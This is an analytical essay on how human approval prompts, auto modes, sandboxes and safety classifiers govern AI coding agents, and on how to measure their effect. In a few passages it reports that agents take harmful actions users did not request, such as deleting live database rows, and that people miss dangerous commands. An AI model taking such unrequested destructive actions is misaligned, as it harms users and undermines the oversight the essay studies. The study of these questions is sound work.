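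Developers can return to code after the agent has written it, but when they answer an approval prompt, they have to predict an action's effect in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to give unchecked approval to four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

The 61% is high partly because it includes anyone who is lax about even one type. For individual types, the share of all developers who were lax ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. If laxness about one type were unrelated to laxness about another, at least 81% of developers would have been lax about something. Only 64% were, so the same developers tended to be lax about several types.

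Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers give their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation came from neither source. The researchers suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task, and note that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project.

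Defaults could help produce this pattern. If two developers with the same attitudes start in different modes and stay there, they will give their agents different amounts of autonomy in every activity. The survey can't separate this effect from real differences in attitude. The surveyed developers do seem willing to override some defaults, since only 27% said they usually used the model their tool selected.

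Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, as one would expect if they trusted the agent. But awareness of the dangers was also associated with less review. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. This may be because experienced users watch the agent's work instead of reading its approval prompts. Of all the developers, 57% said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

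The exact percentages are less reliable than these comparisons. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site for paid studies, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. After screening out careless, duplicate and suspiciously fast responses, they kept 203 of 583. They didn't ask about allow rules, so some developers may have been thinking of actions that never triggered a prompt. The survey also couldn't measure how many dangerous commands the developers had missed.

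Answers about attention also depend on the wording. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of 107 practitioners said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is an underestimate according to the study. Still, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. They may well do so, but it would be unwise to rely on self-reports, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw.

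### Better measures of judgement

The most informative measure compares how often people refuse planted requests that they ought to refuse with how often they refuse ordinary ones. Yan's first group refused 59.6% of unrequested actions and 5.9% of necessary ones, a gap of 54 percentage points. Someone who approves everything or refuses at random would have a gap of zero. Unlike the gap, the approval rate depends directly on how common dangerous commands are, which makes it hard to interpret.

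Planting commands also takes far fewer observations. With one planted command in each of 100 users' sessions, a catch rate of 13.6% would have a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to distinguish it clearly from 60%, which a million ordinary approvals could not do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends testing whether reviewers catch known-bad items planted among the requests they see. A maker that did this in a real product would have to do it rarely and at random, since users who expect a test will read more carefully.

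The same framework suggests recording how long reviewers spend on each request. Approving a long command within half a second is good evidence that the user didn't read it, though a slow approval may only mean that the user was doing something else. Asking a few users what they have just approved, as Microsoft's laboratory study did, would test their understanding directly. If none of this is possible, splitting the approval rate by kind of action would at least show whether users treat risky actions differently.

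Even these measures capture how well users judge requests, not how much they trust the agent. A programmer who reads every command and approves them all may think the agent does good work, but she doesn't trust it enough to stop checking. One who approves everything unread may trust it completely or may be tired. To tell these cases apart, a maker could give users an active choice between keeping the prompts and removing them.

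## Usage records: rising run lengths and auto-approval

Usage records show how people use agents in their own work, where no researcher sets the task or plants a dangerous command. Anthropic's February 2026 study draws on records from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions, and some of its figures come from a sample of 500,000 sessions. On the API, it could analyse only individual tool calls, and it took a random sample of 998,481. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they used Claude to assess properties such as task complexity.

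Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. This median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. A later study by Anthropic found about four turns in a typical session, so roughly one session in 250 would include a turn this long.

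### Whether waiting at a prompt counts

A permission prompt does not end a turn in Anthropic's data. A footnote describes the measurements as "actual elapsed time", which depends on the speed of the model and the user's computing environment. Taken literally, that includes the time before the user answers a prompt, though this is not explicit in the post.

If it does, a user who goes to lunch without answering an approval prompt produces a very long turn in which the agent does nothing. A few such users would affect the 99.9th percentile. If half of all turns contained a prompt, and users left one in 500 of those turns waiting for more than 45 minutes, one turn in 1,000 would last that long for this reason alone.

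SyFI's *TraceLab*, an analysis of public coding-agent logs, found that 21.7% of the elapsed time across 338,000 Codex tool calls fell outside the commands themselves. This is an upper limit on the time spent waiting for approval, because it also includes starting the shell and scheduling the command, and the logs do not retain the approval events needed to separate them. The median gap was 0.16 seconds and the average was 1.38 seconds, so a small number of long gaps make up most of the total. Claude Code in Manual mode prompts users more often than Codex does, so waiting could take up a larger share of its turns.

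Moving users to auto-approve would shorten the longest turns if Anthropic counts time spent waiting at approval prompts, and would have no direct effect if it doesn't. Either way, the rise to 45 minutes did not happen simply because fewer prompts were cutting runs short.

The setting could still lengthen turns indirectly, by changing what people ask for. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it acknowledged that under the manual default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Users who no longer have to stay at the keyboard may hand over bigger jobs, which take longer whether or not the measured time includes waiting for approval.

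### Smooth growth across model releases

The 99.9th percentile of run length rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each release if autonomy depended only on what models can do, and takes the smooth rise as a sign that other factors contributed, such as experienced users building trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

That is a reasonable argument against capability as the only cause, but it doesn't show that capability played a small part. The chart would blur a jump because it plots a seven-day rolling average across all models, and many users probably take longer than a week to try a new model and learn what it can do.

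jellyfishresearch separates its data by model and does find a disturbance. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held at around 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it started lower, went above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90. jellyfishresearch concludes that new models are increasing how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the range of the older model. The spike may have more to do with who tries a new model first, since the earliest adopters are likely to be heavy users with large tasks.

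A change of default can't explain the smooth growth in Anthropic's data either, because Manual mode was Claude Code's default throughout. But the data would show a smooth rise if users gradually switched out of Manual mode, just as it would if their trust slowly grew.

This trickle's contribution can be roughly estimated. Suppose every very long turn comes from an auto-approved session, and the auto-approve share doubled between September and January. Very long turns would then be twice as common. In jellyfishresearch's data, turn length rises from 27 minutes at the 99th percentile to 94 at the 99.9th. In a distribution of that shape, doubling the number of long turns raises the 99.9th percentile by about 45%. That would raise Anthropic's figure from 25 minutes to 36, a little over half of the rise it found. Both assumptions make the setting's estimated effect larger. Anthropic doesn't publish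 monthly figures for the overall auto-approve share, and a rapid inflow of new users, who auto-approve less, would have held that share down.

The mix of users also matters for the later decline. The first explanation Anthropic suggests is that its user base doubled early in 2026. If the new users had accounted for half of all turns and none of the long ones, the same distribution would put the 99.9th percentile at about 31 minutes. The actual figure fell only to 42 minutes, so new users could explain the whole decline even if they ran a fair number of long tasks.

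### From 20% to 40% on auto-approve

Full auto-approve rose gradually, from about 20% of new users' sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust", though it says the manual default may play a part.

Auto mode did not yet exist in this period, so full auto-approve probably meant bypassPermissions in most cases. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, a figure between the shares for new and experienced users. But the February post does not define full auto-approve precisely. Its chart caption describes letting Claude run "without any manual approval". If that includes sessions in which the user had nothing to approve, people who saved enough allow rules would raise the share without changing the mode.

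The mix of users also changes along the curve, from everyone who tried the product at the left end to only those who use it all the time at the right. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out, five months later, had averaged about five sessions a day.

This difference could produce the whole rise. Suppose that 10% of users are heavy users who auto-approve 42% of their sessions from the first day, while the other 90% auto-approve 18% and never reach 750 sessions. New users as a group then auto-approve about 20% of sessions, and those at 750 sessions auto-approve 42%, even though no user's rate has changed.

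The curve would also rise if users discovered the setting gradually. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a terminal session starts, Claude Code checks first for a start-up flag and then for a default the user has saved, so a choice saved once carries over into every later session. If users had about a one in 2,500 chance per session of finding and saving the setting, and nobody ever switched back, the share would rise from 20% to 40% by the 750th session.

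Discovery is a less convincing explanation for the heaviest users, though. The later Anthropic study found that each user message sets off about ten actions on average. At four turns a session, that is about 30,000 actions over 750 sessions. Even if a third of them triggered an approval prompt, a user in Manual mode would have answered 10,000 prompts, and most people would have looked for a way to turn them off long before that.

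Irritation with prompts better explains those users' behaviour. In March, Anthropic described people turning to the sandbox or to `--dangerously-skip-permissions` to escape approval fatigue, and called the flag unsafe in most situations. In February, it had attributed much the same behaviour to trust. The two explanations are compatible, since a user has to trust the agent somewhat before she will take the risk, and irritation may determine when she takes it. But her trust in the agent may not have grown since her first week.

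Records that follow individual users would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Growing trust | Users switch after a stretch of good work and switch back after a serious mistake |
| Slow discovery | Users switch once and stay, at times unrelated to how well the agent has been doing |
| Irritation | Users switch after sessions full of prompts, even when the agent's work was poor |
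| Different people | Those who later reach 750 sessions already auto-approve about 40% of their first 50 |

Anthropic could test the explanation in the last row by using its existing data to examine the early sessions of its heaviest users. This explanation almost certainly accounts for some of the rise, because people who start five sessions a day are unlikely to have begun as average newcomers. Two experiments would help explain the rest. If users switch late because they don't know about auto-approval, the neutral notice suggested earlier would lead many to switch sooner. Giving some users a sandbox, which removes most prompts, would reduce switching if users switch because prompts irritate them.

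### Why experienced users interrupt more

Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may have better instincts for when to intervene, or may take on harder tasks that need more input. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, so some of the shift may come from the product's design.

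Users who get fewer prompts have more left to interrupt. How much of the increase this explains depends on how the interrupt rate differs between modes, which the study does not report. If users interrupt twice as often without prompts as with them, moving from 20% to 40% auto-approve raises the overall rate only from 5% to 5.8%. To explain the full increase to 9%, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in manual ones. (Both calculations assume that sessions in the two modes have the same number of turns.)

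So either the difference between modes is very large, or experienced users interrupt more even within the same mode. The combined number of refusals and interruptions per 100 attempted actions would show whether people object more often or only in a different way.

Longer turns also make interruption rates harder to interpret, because they leave more time to interrupt. A user who steps in once an hour will interrupt a larger share of her turns as they get longer, even though she is no more watchful than before.

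Not every interruption is an act of supervision, either. Anthropic analysed 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help to carry on alone.

Baumann and colleagues find a lower and steadier interruption rate among open-source developers who publish their Claude Code logs. These developers interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate changed little from January to September 2026. Over the same months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% to over 50%. If delegating more work led people to interrupt more, the rate should have gone up. These results don't rule out Anthropic's pattern, because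 Baumann and colleagues track calendar time instead of each user's experience.

Their data also suggest that some interruptions are responses to an approval prompt. Requests to leave planning and start work account for only 0.1% of tool calls, but they are the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Claude Code prompts the user for approval at this point, so many of these users may have been rejecting a plan. If rejections can be logged as interruptions, interrupt rates depend partly on how often the product prompts for approval.

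The two studies differ on how often the agent asks questions. Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt. They call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising. It may come from how questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped.

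### Could the agents have done more?

Anthropic claims there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of its evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

These figures show that people stepped in less as the agent succeeded more, as one would expect if staff were responding sensibly to a better agent. They don't show that the agent had capacity to spare in December. To find out, Anthropic would have to give the agent more latitude on similar tasks and see whether it still succeeded. The post doesn't specify whether approving a prompt counts as an intervention. If it does, staff who changed their permission mode would have lowered the number of interventions even if the agent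 hadn't improved.

The other part of the evidence is a comparison with time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile run length in its own usage data, 42 minutes. The gap has since grown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. The 99.9th percentile run length in Baumann and colleagues' data, which extend to September, is 55 minutes.

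But a time horizon measures human working time, and a turn measures how long the agent runs. If Opus 4.5 worked seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn would contain about five hours of human work, and the gap would disappear. For 16 hours and 55 minutes, the agent would have to work about 17 times as fast as a person. jellyfishresearch mixes the two units when it projects from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

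METR also tests models without human involvement or real consequences, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds at 50% of them. Few people would delegate a day's work to a model that fails half the time. Most turns are short because users ask for small things, so turn length doesn't show how a model would do on large tasks.

Anthropic notes most of these differences. In a footnote, it says that it does not attempt to reason across the two metrics, but in the main text it concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. It is safer to follow the footnote and not draw conclusions from the two metrics together.

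A fair comparison would need both figures in the same unit. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a language model reads the transcript of a real session and estimates how long the work would have taken a person without AI. When checked against 34 estimates by METR staff, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three on average, with occasional larger errors. If an analyst applied this method to the longest turns in Claude Code, that error would still be small compared with a factor of 17.

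There may well still be a gap, since most sessions among the heaviest users ran without full auto-approve. If users' caution explains the gap, it would close as they gained good experience. But if it comes from the manual default, it would close as soon as the maker changed that setting, and until then its size would reflect the maker's caution more than the users'.

A maker might also have good reason to leave capacity unused, since approval prompts exist to prevent rare but serious mistakes. An agent that could finish 95% of its work alone has unused autonomy by Anthropic's standard, but whether users should grant that autonomy depends largely on what happens in the other 5%.

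### Customers who build their own controls

Companies that build on Anthropic's API don't inherit Claude Code's manual default, so their data might seem a cleaner test. In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

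Human involvement therefore seems common even where Claude Code's default doesn't apply. But each of these customers has its own default, and the 73% is an average that doesn't show any of them individually. A customer service product may send every refund to an employee for approval, while a monitoring agent may run all night with nobody present. The figure doesn't reflect a choice by the person using the product in either case.

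The true share of calls with human involvement is probably lower than 73%. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript might include a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

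The sample also consists of calls rather than deployments, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls on one job counts as much as 100 agents that make ten each. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where agents make many calls in a row.

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring harder tasks. Customers' settings could also explain the difference. A company that builds an agent to search for software vulnerabilities will probably design it to run unattended, while one that builds an assistant for small code edits may have it ask before each change. Complexity and autonomy would then rise together because of how developers built their products, even if no user ever changed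 a setting. Anthropic can't link API calls into sessions or observe its customers' products directly, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Which records include the permission mode

Other usage reports measure similar things without the information needed to separate out the setting.

| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile | What it records about permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 45 seconds | About 42 minutes | Share on full auto-approve, charted separately from turn length |
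| jellyfishresearch | 1 minute | 94 minutes | No permission mode reported |
| Baumann and colleagues | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes | Results split by who wrote the code, not by mode |
| SyFI (Codex calls) | Not a measure of turns | Not a measure of turns | Approval events not retained |

The first three describe Claude Code, but their 99.9th percentiles differ by more than a factor of two. This gap is larger than the increase Anthropic reports between September and January. The three use different populations and definitions.

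jellyfishresearch works in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between the start and the end, so its median of one minute is the lowest value a turn can have. It bounds turns by "human interactions". If clicking yes at a prompt counts as one, Manual mode chops its turns into pieces, while in Anthropic's data the same prompt leaves the turn whole and may even lengthen it. Combining the two sets of figures could then hide the effect of the setting, because it would push them in opposite directions.

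The same definition affects jellyfishresearch's findings on supervision, which it measures as the share of a turn's time in which the human is involved. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since three minutes of attention is most of a five-minute turn but about 3% of a 94-minute one. Low supervision by this measure therefore doesn't mean that users had become less careful or had turned their prompts off.

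According to Cursor's *Auto review*, only a small share of agent actions reach the classifier that decides whether to allow them, because allowlists or the sandbox already cover many commands. A count of reviewed or blocked actions would therefore mostly reflect how the allowlist and sandbox were set up, and a user who widened her allowlist would seem to have a safer agent.

Claude Code's logs, at least, already record whether a person or a setting accepted each tool call, so an analyst with access to them could compare the lengths of turns with and without approval prompts.

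## What happened when a default was changed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Manual mode with auto mode as Claude Code's default for people on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Changing one setting on a known date for only some users is close to an experiment that would measure the effect of a default. However, the usage figures Anthropic published about the change are from a week before it, and the company changed several other things at around the same time.

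### Who moved to auto mode

Anthropic announced the change on 7 August, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* a week later that it had taken effect. New sessions started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Claude Code showed a notice the first time this happened. Users who had saved a different default kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether to switch. Companies on the Enterprise plan and customers who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

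These rules protected people who had saved a setting, but not everyone who preferred Manual mode. While Manual mode was the default, people who liked it had no reason to save it. On 14 August, the new default switched those who hadn't to auto mode, along with everyone who had never looked at the setting.

Claude Code also used the one-time question only to ask people with another default whether they wanted auto mode. It didn't ask people who had chosen auto mode whether they wanted to leave it. Some people accepted the offer by accident. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, Anthropic fixed a bug in which an extra press of Enter at the end of setup accepted the offer to make auto mode the default. It also fixed one in which a user who typed a message over the offer lost the message, and pressing Enter to send it accepted the offer.

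On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. The update included no Claude Code usage figures for the period since August. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, in version 2.1.283 or later. Organisations that had applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, stayed in Manual mode.

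Some developers who build their own agents on Claude now get a similar default. On 4 November, Anthropic changed a Claude Code command that helps them set up an agent. The command now gives the new agent's built-in tools an automatic approval policy unless the developer opts out.

### Nine times longer between interruptions

Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude now goes nine times as long without an interruption as it did under the old default. Vorwerck doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated the figure or what it counted as an interruption.

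At constant rates, a ninefold increase in run length means that eight in nine stops disappeared. In the earlier example, removing every prompt made runs only five times longer. But if completing a task doesn't count as an interruption, the same agent has 27 interruptions an hour with prompts and three without, so its runs become nine times longer. Under that definition, a change of setting could produce the ninefold increase by itself.

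In practice, auto mode doesn't remove every prompt. Before it existed, an engineer at Nuro built a similar filter, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. In the example, that would leave 2.4 prompts an hour and make the time between interruptions five times longer. If auto mode also halved the number of questions the agent asks, that time would be about six times longer.

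A larger problem is that, on 7 August, auto mode was the default only for people who had set it themselves or whose employers had, including Anthropic's own staff. The claim made that day therefore probably compared sessions in which people or their employers had chosen auto mode with sessions in Manual mode.

People who chose auto mode early were probably not typical. According to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), the mode reached the Pro plan only that week. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m. He probably would not have started that job in a mode that needed him at the keyboard. Not everyone who liked auto mode had such long jobs; one engineer at Gusto mostly works in twenty-minute bursts. But if people with long jobs were more likely to choose auto mode, their runs would have been longer than other people's in any mode. If their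 runs would have been 1.8 times as long anyway, the setting would have to account for only a fivefold increase.

The change did not loosen supervision for everyone. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode in June, and a user who accepted the offer to leave that mode gained a classifier that could block her agent's actions. Auto mode also suspends allow rules that let the agent run almost anything, such as one allowing every Python command. A user with such a rule in Manual mode might have had few prompts and no checks, so auto mode would have reviewed more of her agent's actions.

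### More pull requests and fewer harmful actions

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies on the Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a project. This figure also predates the new default, so it may compare people who chose auto mode with people who didn't.

Suppose heavy users of Claude Code submit twice as many pull requests as other users, whatever mode they work in. If half the people in auto mode are heavy users, compared with a fifth of those in Manual mode, the auto group submits 25% more pull requests per person even though the mode has no effect.

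On the other hand, 25% is about what one would expect if the mode had an effect. If there are 24 prompts per hour of agent work and the agent waits 30 seconds at each, that hour of work takes 72 minutes, so removing the prompts would let a user get 20% more done in the same time. With waits of 37.5 seconds, the gain would be 25%. This assumes that the user's output depends on how fast the agent works. A user who does something else while the agent waits, or whose colleagues take days to review her code, would gain less.

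The same problem affects a comparison of harm. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

But some people leave auto mode when a mistake could do serious harm. Vorwerck's Gusto engineer does so for work on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends that users review such high-stakes changes themselves. If the flagged manual sessions involved live systems 2.6 times as often as the flagged auto sessions, that difference in work could explain the whole gap. However, when the auto classifier and the paid testers described earlier judged the same commands, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous ones.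 Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the mode itself, though the data don't show how much.

### Enterprise users as a control group

Anthropic could do better by comparing the same plans before and after 14 August. On its own, a before-and-after comparison would attribute everything that changed in those weeks to the default. Enterprise users, who kept the Manual default at first, can serve as a control group. The estimate is then:

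*effect of the change = change on the plans that got the new default − change on the Enterprise plan*

Suppose average run length rose from 4 minutes in early August to 9 in early September on the Max plan, and from 5 to 5.5 on the Enterprise plan. The estimated effect of changing the default is the difference between the two increases, 5 minutes minus 0.5, or 4.5 minutes. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It allows the two groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that their average run lengths would have changed by the same amount if Anthropic had not changed the default.

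Anthropic's *Release notes*, its changelog and the August announcement give reasons to doubt that assumption:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Pro, Max and Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 | Available | Available, but administrators could restrict models |
| 7 August | Classifier charges ended | Yes | No |
| 14 August | Auto mode became the default | Yes | No |
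| 19 September | Auto mode's checks moved to a free classifier on Anthropic's servers | Already free | Yes |
| 22 September | Opus replaced Sonnet as the default model | Pro and cheaper Team seats only | Already Opus |
| Probably late September or later | Auto mode became the default on every plan | Already the default | Yes |

The control group therefore lasted about six weeks, possibly somewhat longer.

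Opus 5 may have lengthened runs more on some plans than on others, and a comparison between plans would cancel out only an equal increase. Until 22 September, the default model was Sonnet for Pro users and people with cheaper Team seats, and Opus for Max, Enterprise and premium Team users. If Opus 5 made runs longer, it probably did so more on the Enterprise plan than on the Pro plan, which would make the effect of the new permission default look smaller than it was. An analyst could avoid much of this bias by comparing Enterprise users only with Max and premium Team users, and by starting the "before" period after 24 July.

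The control group can't remove the effect of ending classifier charges, because Enterprise users kept paying them until September. The charge was small, but removing it may have persuaded some people to try auto mode. Anthropic ended the charges for other users a week before it changed the default, so any rise in auto use between 7 and 13 August would roughly measure the immediate combined effect of the lower price and the publicity.

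Enterprise users were also under growing pressure to leave Manual mode. In August, Anthropic reminded their administrators that they could make auto mode the default for their staff. The option to switch to auto mode from within a permission prompt requires a later version of Claude Code than the new default does, and people in Manual mode see the most prompts. On 23 September, Anthropic added a recommendation for auto mode to a command that summarises a user's recent sessions, with an estimate of how many prompts auto mode could have handled. Each of these would move some of the control group into auto mode and make the estimated effect too small.

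Interrupt rates would be especially hard to compare. On 17 September, Claude Code gained a key that interrupts the agent and sends it any waiting messages. Six days later, Anthropic changed that key to move running tools to the background instead of cancelling the turn. These changes alone could have made the number of interruptions rise and then fall within a week.

On 22 September, Anthropic changed another default that affects run length, the effort setting in Claude Code, which controls how much reasoning a model does. Effort levels that users had saved before Anthropic made the setting specific to each model stopped applying to new models such as Opus 5.5, which start at their own default until the user picks a level. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had kept users' saved permission modes.

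Even with perfect controls, the effects of the default and the model couldn't simply be added together. In the earlier example, a better model that asked one fewer question an hour lengthened runs far more without prompts than with them. If that model and the new mode arrive together, average runs go from 2 minutes to 12. The mode accounts for 8 of the 10 extra minutes if it is counted before the model, and 9.9 if it is counted after. Anthropic expects the two to reinforce each other, since it says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Opus 5 running for hours.

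Two smaller comparisons could help. Auto mode became the default in version 2.1.228 on Mac and Linux but only in version 2.1.233 on native Windows, so for a short time people on the same plan had different defaults depending on their operating system. They had access to the same models at the same prices, although Windows users may well do different work. Organisations with the HIPAA configuration, for whom auto mode isn't the default, are a longer-lasting control group. But they handle sensitive data, and more organisations may have joined this group after Anthropic let administrators apply the configuration themselves in July. Claude Code also tells their terminal users that auto mode isn't their default and which keys switch to it.

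### Assigning the default at random

Random assignment would remove most of these problems. Claude Code already fetches some of its settings from Anthropic's servers, so the company could have randomly assigned half of August's new users to start in each mode. The new models, the end of the charges and the publicity would have affected both groups equally.

Suppose that, after a month, 25% of people with the Manual default and 85% of those with the auto default are using auto mode. The average user's runs last 4 minutes in the Manual group and 8.5 minutes in the auto group. (These figures average each person's runs first, so that someone with many short runs doesn't count more than someone with a few long ones.)

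Chance makes the two groups alike, so about 25% of each would use auto mode under either default, and about 15% would use Manual mode under either. Their runs should be equally long in both groups. The whole difference of 4.5 minutes must then come from the 60% who follow the default:

*average gain among followers = (8.5 − 4) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 7.5 minutes*

The experiment gives this average without identifying any individual follower. It would also show how misleading a ninefold figure can be. The following run lengths fit the example:

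| | Share of users | Manual default | Auto default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use auto mode under either default | 25% | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Use Manual mode under either default | 15% | 1.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Follow the default | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| All users | 100% | 4 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

Under the Manual default, people in auto mode have runs nine times as long as everyone else's. Moving someone who follows the default to auto mode makes their runs 6.6 times as long, and changing the default roughly doubles the average run length across all users. A company could truthfully report any of these ratios, but only the last measures the new default's effect on its overall average.

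The 7.5-minute estimate requires that the default affect run length only by changing which mode people use. This would not hold if an auto default convinced users that the agent was safe, and even those who returned to Manual mode then gave it larger tasks. The estimate also requires, like the earlier ones, that there be no defiers.

One person's default must not affect another person's runs. Colleagues give each other advice and can share a project's settings, so on the Team plan it would be better to assign whole companies at random. The analyst must also count people in the group they started in, even if they switch modes. People who stop using the product are harder to deal with, because if cautious users left after finding themselves in auto mode, the remaining users would have longer runs on average even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

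Both groups also need the same definition of a stop. If a permission prompt ends a run, part of the 7.5 minutes comes from having fewer prompts, even if the agent does the same work. The experiment would still measure how the default affects the published figure, but a longer run wouldn't necessarily mean users had handed over more work. Measuring task size, refusals and harmful actions in the same experiment would help show whether they had.

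Such an experiment wouldn't have to be large. If users' average run lengths had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, 2,000 people in each group would give a margin of error of about two minutes around the 7.5. But it would have to run for several months, because many people might leave Manual mode as the prompts accumulated, and some might leave auto mode after a bad experience.

### Cursor's sandbox

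Cursor introduced its sandbox over about three months. Haugland's figure of 40% fewer stops implies runs up to about 1.7 times as long, if nothing else changed. The effect across the whole product would be much smaller, because only a third of requests ran in the sandbox. If those requests involved as much agent work as the others, total stops would fall by 13% and average runs would lengthen by 15%.

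Some of the longer runs may not have been useful. When Cursor first tested agents in the sandbox, they often repeated the same failing command without asking for more permission. An agent that does this stops less often but achieves nothing. Cursor fixed this by naming the restriction responsible and, in some cases, recommending that the agent ask for permission. The fix would have made runs more productive but may have added stops, so the 40% could depend on whether Cursor measured it before or after.

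The 40% also reflects any other differences between the people who had the sandbox and those who didn't. A company can remove those differences during a gradual rollout by picking at random who gets the feature first, then comparing those users with the ones still waiting for it in the same week. Haugland doesn't explain how Cursor chose who got the sandbox first. Anthropic had a similar opportunity when it extended auto mode to its other apps in October.

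### Cursor's agent as the default mode

Another of Cursor's defaults determined whether a request went to its agent. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied how companies' output changed after the agent became the default way of generating code. Schulz (2025), in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, summarises the study for Cursor and reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests into their projects, relative to the trend at companies that weren't using Cursor.

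Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports a comparison of 24 organisations with access to Cursor and eight without. The companies did not reverse significantly more of their merged changes over the next six months. The number of lines and files in each pull request didn't change significantly either, so developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces.

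But Sarkar's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the default, because the 24 organisations already used Cursor and the eight in the control group didn't use it during the study. The 39% could therefore include the effect of anything that made Cursor more useful in those months, such as better models or other new features. Cursor had also released the agent in November 2024, and some developers would have continued to adopt it under the old default. A study that isolated the default would have to compare organisations that all had the agent but had different starting modes.

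The size of the result also suggests that the default didn't cause all of it. Suppose all developers had been equally productive before, the default led 60% of them to start using the agent, and nobody else's output changed. Those 60% would have had to produce 65% more to raise the total by 39%. That is possible, but it is much more than the 25% Anthropic reports for auto mode users, which may itself partly reflect differences between users. The control group also had only eight organisations, so if one of them merged 40% less for some unrelated reason, the group's average would fall by five percentage points.

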